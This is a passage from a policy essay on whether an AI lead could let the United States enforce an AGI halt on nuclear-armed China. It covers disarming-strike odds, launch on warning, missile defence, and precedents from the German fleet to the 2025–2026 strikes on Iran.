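A fault shared by all the attacker's warheads would make these odds worse, and if the rival launched its missiles before the warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos.

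Unlike fixed silos, submarines and mobile launchers depend on concealment, and AI could help an attacker detect their faint traces in data from satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted signals. Lieber and Press point out that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Press says the Soviet Union often didn't know how well its submarines were hidden. This is a problem for Fearon's argument, which relies on the threatened state to respond, because a state may not realise that it needs to.

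*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physics has. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, since much of that cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. The leading state could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to look for mobile launchers and submarine wakes, laser satellites that can detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow the submarines they found. It could also put tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit.

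In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses a spending contest. The defender wins if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's missiles cost the same as before. But if each missile also releases ten $10,000 decoys that the defender can't tell from the warhead, the defender needs eleven interceptors. Those cost $1.1 million, the same as the missile and its decoys. Pimpale's forecast therefore depends on AI that can recognise decoys as well as on cheap interceptors.

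Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction in Foreign Affairs in 2025, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would help an attacker with almost every part of preventing nuclear retaliation, but probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the submarines are getting quieter, and the oceans are getting noisier. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, or hide roads under netting. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

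An attacker also has to disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, since a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then risk the country on the result.

The two sides disagree more about whether rivals would have time to adapt than about these techniques. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build, and China could watch them being deployed. Winter-Levy worries more about a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects, because China might not notice it. If AI progress became very fast, American forces could gain a temporary advantage before China knew it had to respond. Even then, he expects testing, military bureaucracy and political caution to slow the United States down.

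### Why partial success is dangerous

AI could make a disarming strike more likely to work without making it safe to try. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the least that a state must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys all the rival's weapons, D is the harm from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. The paper contrasts this with the AGI race, where it assumes the winner dominates completely and has no retaliation to fear. If Fearon is right, that assumption is wrong, and the nuclear formula still applies after one side has AGI.

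Suppose a rival has four submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker has to destroy all 54. Ignoring the cost of the attempt, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 54 | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 15 times the harm from retaliation |
| 99% | 58% | 0.7 times that harm |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.06 times that harm |

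A difference of a few percentage points can turn an absurd gamble into one that a frightened leader might take. Fearon's argument implies that nobody could measure that difference in advance. China would therefore have to worry about which figure American leaders believed, even if the true figure was 95%.

The formula also treats the survival of one launcher as total failure. Winter-Levy explains that American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible because losing two cities is better than losing twenty. Many academics think this is pointless and dangerous. If a strike destroyed 90% of China's 600 warheads, 60 would be left, and a missile shield might stop some of those. An American president might still find the risk from 60 warheads unacceptable, but China could reasonably fear that the next president would accept it.

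*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired American general John Shanahan, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. The state could respond by building more weapons, but that takes years, and it could change its launch procedures much sooner.

One such change is launch on warning, in which a state fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and China. If a government needs ten minutes to confirm the attack and send the order, its leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave them no time to decide. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, thinks the changes in China's sensors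 and chain of command are better evidence of its nuclear doctrine than its growing number of warheads, and have graver consequences.

A government that fears losing contact with its forces might also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that this makes retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors, expect states that fear a disarming strike to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

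Or a government could automate the launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that automation might make nuclear threats more believable when they would otherwise be doubted, including threats that support aggression. A rival resisting a halt could announce that its computers would launch missiles if someone attacked its main AI data centres. That might deter enforcement, but a power failure or a false report could then start a nuclear war. Several nuclear states say they will keep humans in control of launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* objects that they haven't agreed what this means or how to enforce it.

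A search for hidden data centres would add to these fears, because a satellite used to look for chips in a tunnel in western China could also find a missile launcher. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if a disarming strike remained impossible, the fear of one could make states quick to launch their weapons in a crisis.

Press thinks states can still protect their arsenals without the dangers of launch on warning or a major expansion, by combining mobile weapons with hardened ones and using several means of delivery. An attacker would then have to solve several problems at once, and an attack on one part of the force might give warning to the rest. A state with such an arsenal could risk waiting when the evidence was unclear. But it would have to start building years before it needed the protection.

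### How rivals have reacted to missile defence

Governments have already tried to build one part of enforcement capability, a missile shield, and their attempts give some evidence of how rivals react. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders regarded it as preparation for a first strike, since a shield is most useful against the few missiles that survive such a strike. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine the research to laboratories. Reagan refused, and the talks broke down.

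The Soviet position then softened. Early in 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued in Moscow that the shield would never work well and that the Soviet Union shouldn't hold up arms cuts because of it. That year Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate them. He had other reasons to want an agreement, but growing doubts about the shield made it easier to reach. Such doubts would be little help to an enforcing power, because it needs a shield that works.

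Russia later reacted to American missile defences by developing weapons to get round them. Fearon thinks these defences, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Russia has also developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take roundabout routes to avoid radar. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes the missile partly as a hedge against defences the United States might build in future, and reports that experts don't expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon.

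Burevestnik might also make a crisis more dangerous. Because it could stay in the air for a long time, Russia could launch it early to keep it safe. The United States might see the launch as a warning to back down or as the start of an attack.

The current American missile defense project is Golden Dome, which Donald Trump ordered in January 2025 and which includes plans for interceptors in space. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the project has the comparatively modest aims of protecting against strikes on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Lamb and Grego call the plan unworkable in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026),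 and argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that it also threatens stability. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without giving the protection it promises.

These criticisms are compatible, because a rival has to plan for what a shield might become. Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising in May 2025. China's nuclear expansion began long before that, so Golden Dome can't have started it, though it gives China a reason to continue. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang interprets Chinese sources as showing that the size of the force has always followed the leaders' view of who their main adversary is, and that this adversary is now the United States.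 Many people in Washington instead see a sprint to match the American arsenal.

Over four decades, rivals answered American missile defence with protests, new weapons and demands for limits, but none attacked the United States to stop it. This is some evidence that a rival would not go to war over a half-built enforcement capability, though it would be stronger if any of the shields had come close to working. Moscow could wait in the 1980s because it had thousands of warheads and cheap ways to get more of them through. If AI removed those options, waiting would be much riskier.

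### What a secure arsenal does to a lead

A rival that is sure it can retaliate with nuclear weapons has less reason to attack an American AI project. However far behind it falls in AI, it can still make a war ruinous for the United States, so it can expect tolerable terms later. But its arsenal also makes the American lead less useful for enforcing a halt. Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would be decisive depends on the United States being able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can fire them. If it can't, the United States may have the best AI and still be unable to shut down a Chinese project that Beijing is willing to risk nuclear war to keep.

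The United States could try to avoid this problem by targeting only China's AI and leaving its nuclear forces alone. China would find that less frightening if it believed that was the only aim. But the United States could then go only as far as China would tolerate. It might slow Chinese projects with chip controls and occasional sabotage, but a halt would require stopping every project for years. The United States could use much more force against countries without nuclear weapons, but China, its closest competitor in AI, has hundreds of them.

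Supporters of enforcement can't easily promise to leave China's nuclear deterrent secure and also to compel China on the matters it cares about most. But if they try to overcome the deterrent, they give China a very strong reason to act before they succeed.

Timing makes this worse. In his November 2026 letter to investors, Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence in 2028. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Pimpale doesn't expect AI to make disarming strikes realistic until the 2030s. If all three are right, China will see a huge American lead in AI while its nuclear buildup is incomplete and before the United States can safely disarm it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) suggests Xi Jinping might already reasonably suppose that the United States will act before China has finished arming. He thinks the most obvious way for Xi to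 act first would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the island's chip factories.

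## How rivals answered earlier bids for military dominance

Other governments have faced a choice somewhat like China's, when another country was building a weapon that might leave them at its mercy. Five cases are useful, though none closely matches AI. In the first two, a country sought a military advantage over a rival strong enough to respond. In the other three, a strong country had to decide whether to attack a weaker one's nuclear programme.

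Those three show when a state attacks a buildup it fears, which is a risk for an enforcing power. They also show how well force can stop a foreign programme, which is what an enforcing power hopes to do.

| Years | Who was building | Who felt threatened | Did anyone attack the buildup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1914 | Germany (a battle fleet) | Britain | No |
| 1945–1949 | The United States (atomic bombs) | The Soviet Union | No |
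| 1963–1964 | China (its first bomb) | The United States | No |
| 1981 | Iraq (a reactor) | Israel | Yes |
| 2025–2026 | Iran (enriched uranium) | Israel and the United States | Yes |

### Germany's fleet and the danger zone

Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office from 1897, used the term "danger zone" for the years when the German navy would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it.

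Tirpitz didn't expect to match the Royal Navy, but he wanted a battle fleet that Britain would be afraid to fight. In a memo drafted in February 1900, which appears in GHDI's *The “Risk Fleet”*, his office ruled out a campaign against British merchant shipping because Britain was too far ahead in overseas bases and ships. The battle fleet was meant to be two-thirds the size of Britain's, according to the historian Holger Herwig, quoted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Britain might still win a battle, but it could lose so many ships that its empire would be exposed to other naval powers, such as France and Russia.

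Britain knew most of this, because Germany set out its shipbuilding programme in public laws. German leaders feared that the British would attack before the fleet was ready, as they had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to stop France from taking the Danish fleet. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, did suggest such an attack to Edward VII, who told him he must be mad.

Britain responded to Germany's naval expansion by building more ships and improving relations with its other rivals. It settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, so heavy losses in a battle with Germany would no longer leave it vulnerable to them. It ordered eight modern battleships in the 1909 programme alone, and in 1912 it aimed to have 60% more of them than Germany. Historians disagree about how far Admiral Fisher's earlier reforms were aimed at Germany, but the later shipbuilding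 clearly was.

The danger zone lasted much longer than Tirpitz's plan allowed. The historian Michael Clemmesen writes that when the Kaiser met his commanders in December 1912, Tirpitz argued against an early war partly because the Kiel Canal and the naval base at Heligoland were unfinished. By 1913 he was willing to accept ten modern battleships for every 16 British ones. That ratio, 62.5%, was close to the two-thirds he had wanted, but it didn't keep Britain out of the war in 1914.

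This case mostly supports those who expect a bid for dominance to provoke rivals. It also shows that rivals can form alliances, which the debate about AI tends to neglect. China might pool chips, electricity and intelligence with Russia, for example. Believers in a large lead can point out that the richer country kept building until the poorer one gave up the race and spent its money on its army, though the poorer country was the one that had made the bid.

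### The American atomic monopoly

For four years from August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to end atomic weapons. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and its inspectors could enter any country. States that broke the rules would face "condign punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working.

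The Soviet government saw this as disguised American enforcement. Foreign inspectors would learn about Soviet industry while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, and governments friendly to Washington could outvote the Soviet Union on punishments. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before agreeing on controls, and the talks failed.

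Soviet spies had reported on the American project well before Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union had a small programme of its own. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin turned it into a crash programme under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Baruch presented his plan ten months later, so its terms can't have prompted the crash programme. The Soviet Union built closed cities for the project and left them off its maps. On 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki. The month before, American intelligence had judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

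Some Americans wanted to prevent this by force. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* records further calls for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the Truman administration disowned the speech. By then the United States had already lost the monopoly that a preventive war might have preserved.

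The American atomic monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people without forcing the Soviet Union to surrender or stopping its army from overrunning western Europe. The Americans also knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were, and they thought they had plenty of time. Many of them found a surprise attack repugnant.

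The four years of American nuclear monopoly come closest to what a bid for enforcement capability would create, because one country held a weapon nobody else had and proposed to stop everyone else from building it. The Soviet Union responded by racing to build its own bomb in secret. The American lead was twice as long as the one Aschenbrenner wants for AI, and it did not persuade Stalin to give up. Supporters of a large lead can fairly reply that the United States never tried to use its monopoly to gain the power to coerce, since it sent most of its soldiers home and built bombs slowly. The Soviet Union didn't attack, but this is weak evidence about how a rival that can hack or bomb a data centre would behave, because the Soviets had no good way to reach American bomb factories.

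### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Mao Zedong decided to build a nuclear weapon in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to “Strangle the Baby in the Cradle”*, report that a second crisis in 1958 and the American deployment of nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced Mao he had been right. American officials understood at least part of this motive. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study from October 1963 judged that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China in deterring an attack on its territory.

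John F. Kennedy was much more alarmed. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. According to William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Kennedy's national security adviser later dismissed this as just talk, but Burr and Richelson found that officials had begun contingency plans for air attacks. After a meeting with a Taiwanese general in 1963, the CIA and the Pentagon became more interested in covert operations, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

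The planners knew very little about their target. American satellites did not photograph China until August 1960, and the most important sites were so far inland that spy planes struggled to reach them. China gave its plants uninformative names such as Plant 404. American analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and they were startled to learn that the one China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium.

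A few things held the United States back. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused to join in, and acting without Moscow would have been politically damaging. By the time a test looked imminent, Lyndon Johnson was president and campaigning for election. Perhaps most importantly, Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. According to his study, quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), even long-range missiles would not remove China's basic inferiority, and Americans should expect the same small border wars and revolutionary movements as before.

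This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that an attack requires leaders to believe several alarming things at once. Kennedy's officials began looking for ways to attack before anyone had properly analysed the threat, and the case for attacking weakened once someone did. Chinese leaders might similarly decide against attacking American data centres, provided that an official could honestly tell them American AI wouldn't change much. That would be difficult if the United States were openly seeking the power to enforce a halt.

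The decision also made it harder for any later American government to enforce a halt, because the small nuclear programme that Kennedy considered bombing grew into the arsenal that now protects China's data centres.

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs and that the Israeli people would have been lost.

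Iraq's aims are less clear. The reactor was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards and was poorly suited to a weapons programme. In 1981 Iraq's nuclear work was mostly drifting, and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, an article in The National Interest. The article summarises research by the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources that were unavailable before the American invasion of 2003.

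Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

After Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear centre, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the staff grew even more, from 400 to 7,000. Others who knew the programme have questioned Hamza's reliability, so the increase itself is more certain than its size.

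People still disagree about whether Israel's raid worked. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a claim that it halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever, and contrasts this with research by Dan Reiter, who calls the raid's success a myth. A defender of the raid can say that Saddam, who was already at war with Iran, might have expanded the programme anyway. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that the secret weapons programme began after the attack makes this less likely, but it can't show what Saddam would have done with a working reactor in 1985.

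The raid alone didn't end the programme. That took the 1991 Gulf War, which Saddam brought about by invading Kuwait, and the inspections that followed. The raid had successfully hit one visible building, but some sites in the programme that followed it survived the American bombing during the war because, as Fuhrmann notes, the United States didn't know that they existed or where they were.

### Iran since June 2025

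Over 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They started with advantages that few attempts to stop a foreign programme by force have had: overwhelming air superiority, decades of intelligence, and a target without nuclear weapons.

Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence agencies believe it stopped trying to design a warhead in 2003. But it had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60% purity, enough for about ten bombs with further enrichment. The outside world knew a great deal about this work. Before the war, the IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections in Iran each year, which took more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

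The bombing knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to a think tank estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), but it added only months to the time Iran would need to make a weapon. American intelligence had put that time at three to six months before the strikes and raised it to between nine months and a year afterwards, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). If the middle of each range is about right, the attack added six months. These estimates count from the day Iran's leaders decide to build a bomb, not from the date of the strikes.

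A second, longer war began in February 2026 but had not changed the estimate by May, partly because American forces were mostly attacking other targets and partly because the remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The true setback could be larger. Israel has killed several leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

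The attackers also lost track of much of what they wanted to control. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that as of November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to account for the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The uranium is mostly in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles if its tunnels were passable. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites one assessment that well over half of it may be buried at Isfahan, with the rest at two other sites.

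Iran declared an enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran justifies keeping inspectors out by arguing that what they learn could reach the United States and help it plan another attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Any target of enforcement could make the same argument. It may be partly an excuse, but it is hard to call absurd while American leaders are still threatening strikes. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty in arms control.

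Iran may be moving its nuclear work underground. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in a September interview that satellite images showed movement around a construction site at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, but that he had no concrete information about what was happening there. He recalled that Iranian officials had spoken of putting everything in tunnels inside a mountain, safe from attack (Berman, 2026, *IAEA says nuclear watchdog has observed construction at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*).

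Western officials now think the risk of a secret Iranian bomb is higher than it was before the first strikes, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. Prominent Iranians have called for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American intelligence analysts concluded in July that military pressure was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports.

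Still, there is no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb by late 2026. Perhaps it couldn't, or perhaps its leaders feared that an attempt would bring more bombing. Such fear would be evidence for deterrence, but deterrence that requires constant surveillance and an occasional war, even against a country much weaker than China.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann finds that states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Several of those attacks had the same attacker and target, so counting pairs of countries makes it easier to compare attacks with plans that were never carried out.

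| | Attacked | Seriously considered it, but did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target had no nuclear weapons | Allies on Germany; Iran on Iraq; Iraq on Iran; Israel on Iraq; Israel on Syria; United States on Iraq | United States on China; United States on North Korea; South Korea on North Korea; India on Pakistan; Pakistan on India; Egypt on Israel; Soviet Union on South Africa |
| Target had nuclear weapons | Iraq on Israel | United States on Soviet Union; Soviet Union on China; Libya on Israel |

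The table follows Fuhrmann's account, which ends before the attacks on Iran. It lists seven pairs in which one side attacked and ten in which it held back. Most of the attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Fuhrmann counts only two surprise raids outside such wars, Israel's on Osirak in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. The only attack on a nuclear-armed country came during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired a salvo of missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and they landed far from it.

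Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what predicts attacks on nuclear facilities, using data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck or seriously considered striking another's facilities. A history of violent conflict between the two countries is a strong predictor. Its estimated effect is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result.

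Authoritarian governments are also more likely to be attacked. In Fuhrmann's account, every country without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, even though democracies such as India and France also built the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States will accept serious consequences if they find the other side's programme frightening enough.

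This finding suggests that an American bid for enforcement capability could provoke an attack, because it would frighten China badly. But most of the targets in the data couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the finding may not apply to an attack on the United States. According to Fuhrmann's own chapter, the United States chose not to attack China and North Korea partly because the consequences looked too severe.

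The weaker states in these rivalries have rarely attacked. Egypt, Pakistan and Libya each considered striking the nuclear sites of a stronger neighbour or enemy, but didn't do it. Fuhrmann explains that weak states often can't destroy such a programme without help from allies. China is far more capable than any of these three, but a Chinese attack on American data centres would still have no good precedent, since the target would be stronger, democratic and nuclear-armed. The pattern gives more reason to worry that the enforcing power would attack. An American attack on a secret Chinese AI project would resemble the usual past cases in every way except that China can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

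The number of targets also matters. Israel needed to hit only one building in Iraq and one in Syria. The Syrian programme doesn't seem to have recovered, so an attack can work when a country depends on a single plant built with foreign help. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that countries with more advanced capabilities may respond by moving their programme underground and trying harder. By that standard, China's advanced capabilities make it a bad candidate for enforcement.

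### Threats that leave no trace

The historical record probably makes threats look less effective than they are. Suppose 20 governments consider starting a secret weapons programme, and 15 decide against it because they fear an attack. The other five go ahead. A historian who studies only those five will conclude that the threat deterred nobody, although it deterred 15 of the 20.

Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts this kind of gap. If a rival can see a buildup coming and would clearly attack it, the buildup never starts, and historians have no case to study. Evidence about lesser decisions can also stay hidden for decades, and some archives may never open. Foster described Kennedy's thoughts about China in a 1964 interview that remained secret until 1994.

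Deterrence doesn't explain every country's decision not to build a bomb, though. Many never wanted one, couldn't afford one or felt safe under an ally's protection. The clearer successes come from countries that depended on the state making the threat. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. Both relied on American protection, whereas China doesn't.

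Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is another possible precedent, because Britain used naval dominance to enforce a ban on other countries. Britain already had that dominance when the campaign began, so rivals had no chance to stop it first. Weaker countries had to tolerate British coercion, and Brazil finally acted against the trade in 1850, after British warships had attacked slave ships in its waters. The United States, which was harder to coerce, did not agree to let the Royal Navy search American ships until 1862. Even with command of the sea, Britain needed more than half a century to bring the trade close to an end.

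### Where the comparison with AI fails

Warships and reactors take years to build, and governments used that time to change their minds. Kennedy and Johnson had more than three years to consider how to respond to China's bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, says one reason to delay a strike is that a less drastic solution may emerge, as it did when Libya gave up its nuclear programme after international pressure. If AI gives one side a decisive advantage within months, there will be no time to wait for a change of government in Beijing or Washington.

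In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and warned that Germany might have 17 or more modern battleships by the spring of 1912. Germany actually had about nine by then. AI capabilities are harder to measure than battleship numbers, so estimates of a rival's AI could be even further off. That would make it harder both to respond calmly and to time an attack well.

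The Iranian case may make enforcement against AI look easier or harder than it would be. The enriched uranium is difficult to find, but it can be in only one place. A finished AI model fits on a few hard drives, and a spy or an engineer can copy it without removing the original. However, running a model takes a lot of working chips and electricity, which helps the enforcer, whereas uranium can be stored in a tunnel for years. Much would depend on whether the enforcer had to stop a country from training new models or from using those it already had.

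A halt on frontier AI would also require countries to give up more than nuclear controls usually have. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but giving up frontier AI might leave it behind in medicine, industry and ordinary software, so even a government with no military ambitions could resist a halt.

Perhaps the greatest difference is what the weapon can do for its owner. Robert Johnson could reassure Washington about the Chinese bomb because the United States would still have far more bombs, and nuclear weapons have mostly helped countries avoid being conquered. Advocates of a decisive AI lead expect it to let one country overrule all the others. If they are right, China would have much more to fear from American AI than the United States had to fear from a few Chinese bombs, so American restraint in the 1960s is a poor guide to how China would react.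 The old cases remain a better guide than the advocates think if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive.

Fear of losing control of superintelligence could also give China a reason to accept a halt proposed by a country it distrusts. Stalin had no such reason in 1946, because American atomic bombs could not act on their own.

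## What governments believe about AI dominance and how they now act

In 1963 a State Department study weakened the case for bombing China's nuclear plants by changing what American officials thought a Chinese bomb could do. Karl Mueller expects beliefs to matter just as much with AGI. In the editors' summary of his view, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stability depends on what decision makers believe about the technology and expect from it, whatever its actual state. Even if Fearon is right that no AI can reliably disarm a nuclear power, a Chinese leader who thinks an AI is about to disarm China has a reason to attack. Conversely, a leader who thinks superintelligence is hype may not respond to a real threat as it grows.

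Speeches are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because a president who talks about winning may be addressing voters, investors or Beijing. The word "race" is also ambiguous. The editors mention an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that describes five separate AI races between the United States and China. Exercises give some evidence of how beliefs affect decisions. What governments buy, sell and forbid is probably better evidence of their beliefs than what they say.

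### What players do in exercises

RAND runs "day after AGI" exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. According to RAND, players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis, work out what it means and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a scenario RAND ran six times. In it, China pushes for AGI (with a $200 billion budget, according to Girven), and the Americans have to decide how to react. Players who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted more aggressive responses.

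This fits Mueller's view, and also Burdette and Demelash's finding that an attack requires alarming beliefs. Everyone had the same scenario, but their conclusions depended on what they thought AGI would do for its owner. Their policy views may instead have shaped their beliefs about AGI, since people who already favour a hard line on China may find the first-mover advantage easier to believe. Six runs are also a small sample, and the participants faced no real consequences for their decisions. Most importantly, the scenario's designers wrote China's moves, so the exercise is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American bid for dominance.

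Another game did include a team for each country. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The game was set in 2026. In the real 2026, the United States still sells China some AI chips, and China has not invaded Taiwan. That doesn't refute the moderator, because the real controls are looser than the game's. But the higher odds of invasion were the moderator's judgement, not something a Chinese government chose.

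The most troubling result comes from a closed-door crisis exercise that wasn't about AI, which Swaine (2026) recalls in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If restraint can be misread in a familiar kind of crisis, an American promise to use a new and secret capability only against AI projects would probably reassure China even less.

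### What Washington says and does

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The commission only advises Congress, and private companies still build American frontier AI. But the proposal was public, so Chinese officials have known for two years that an official American body wants something like the US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe.

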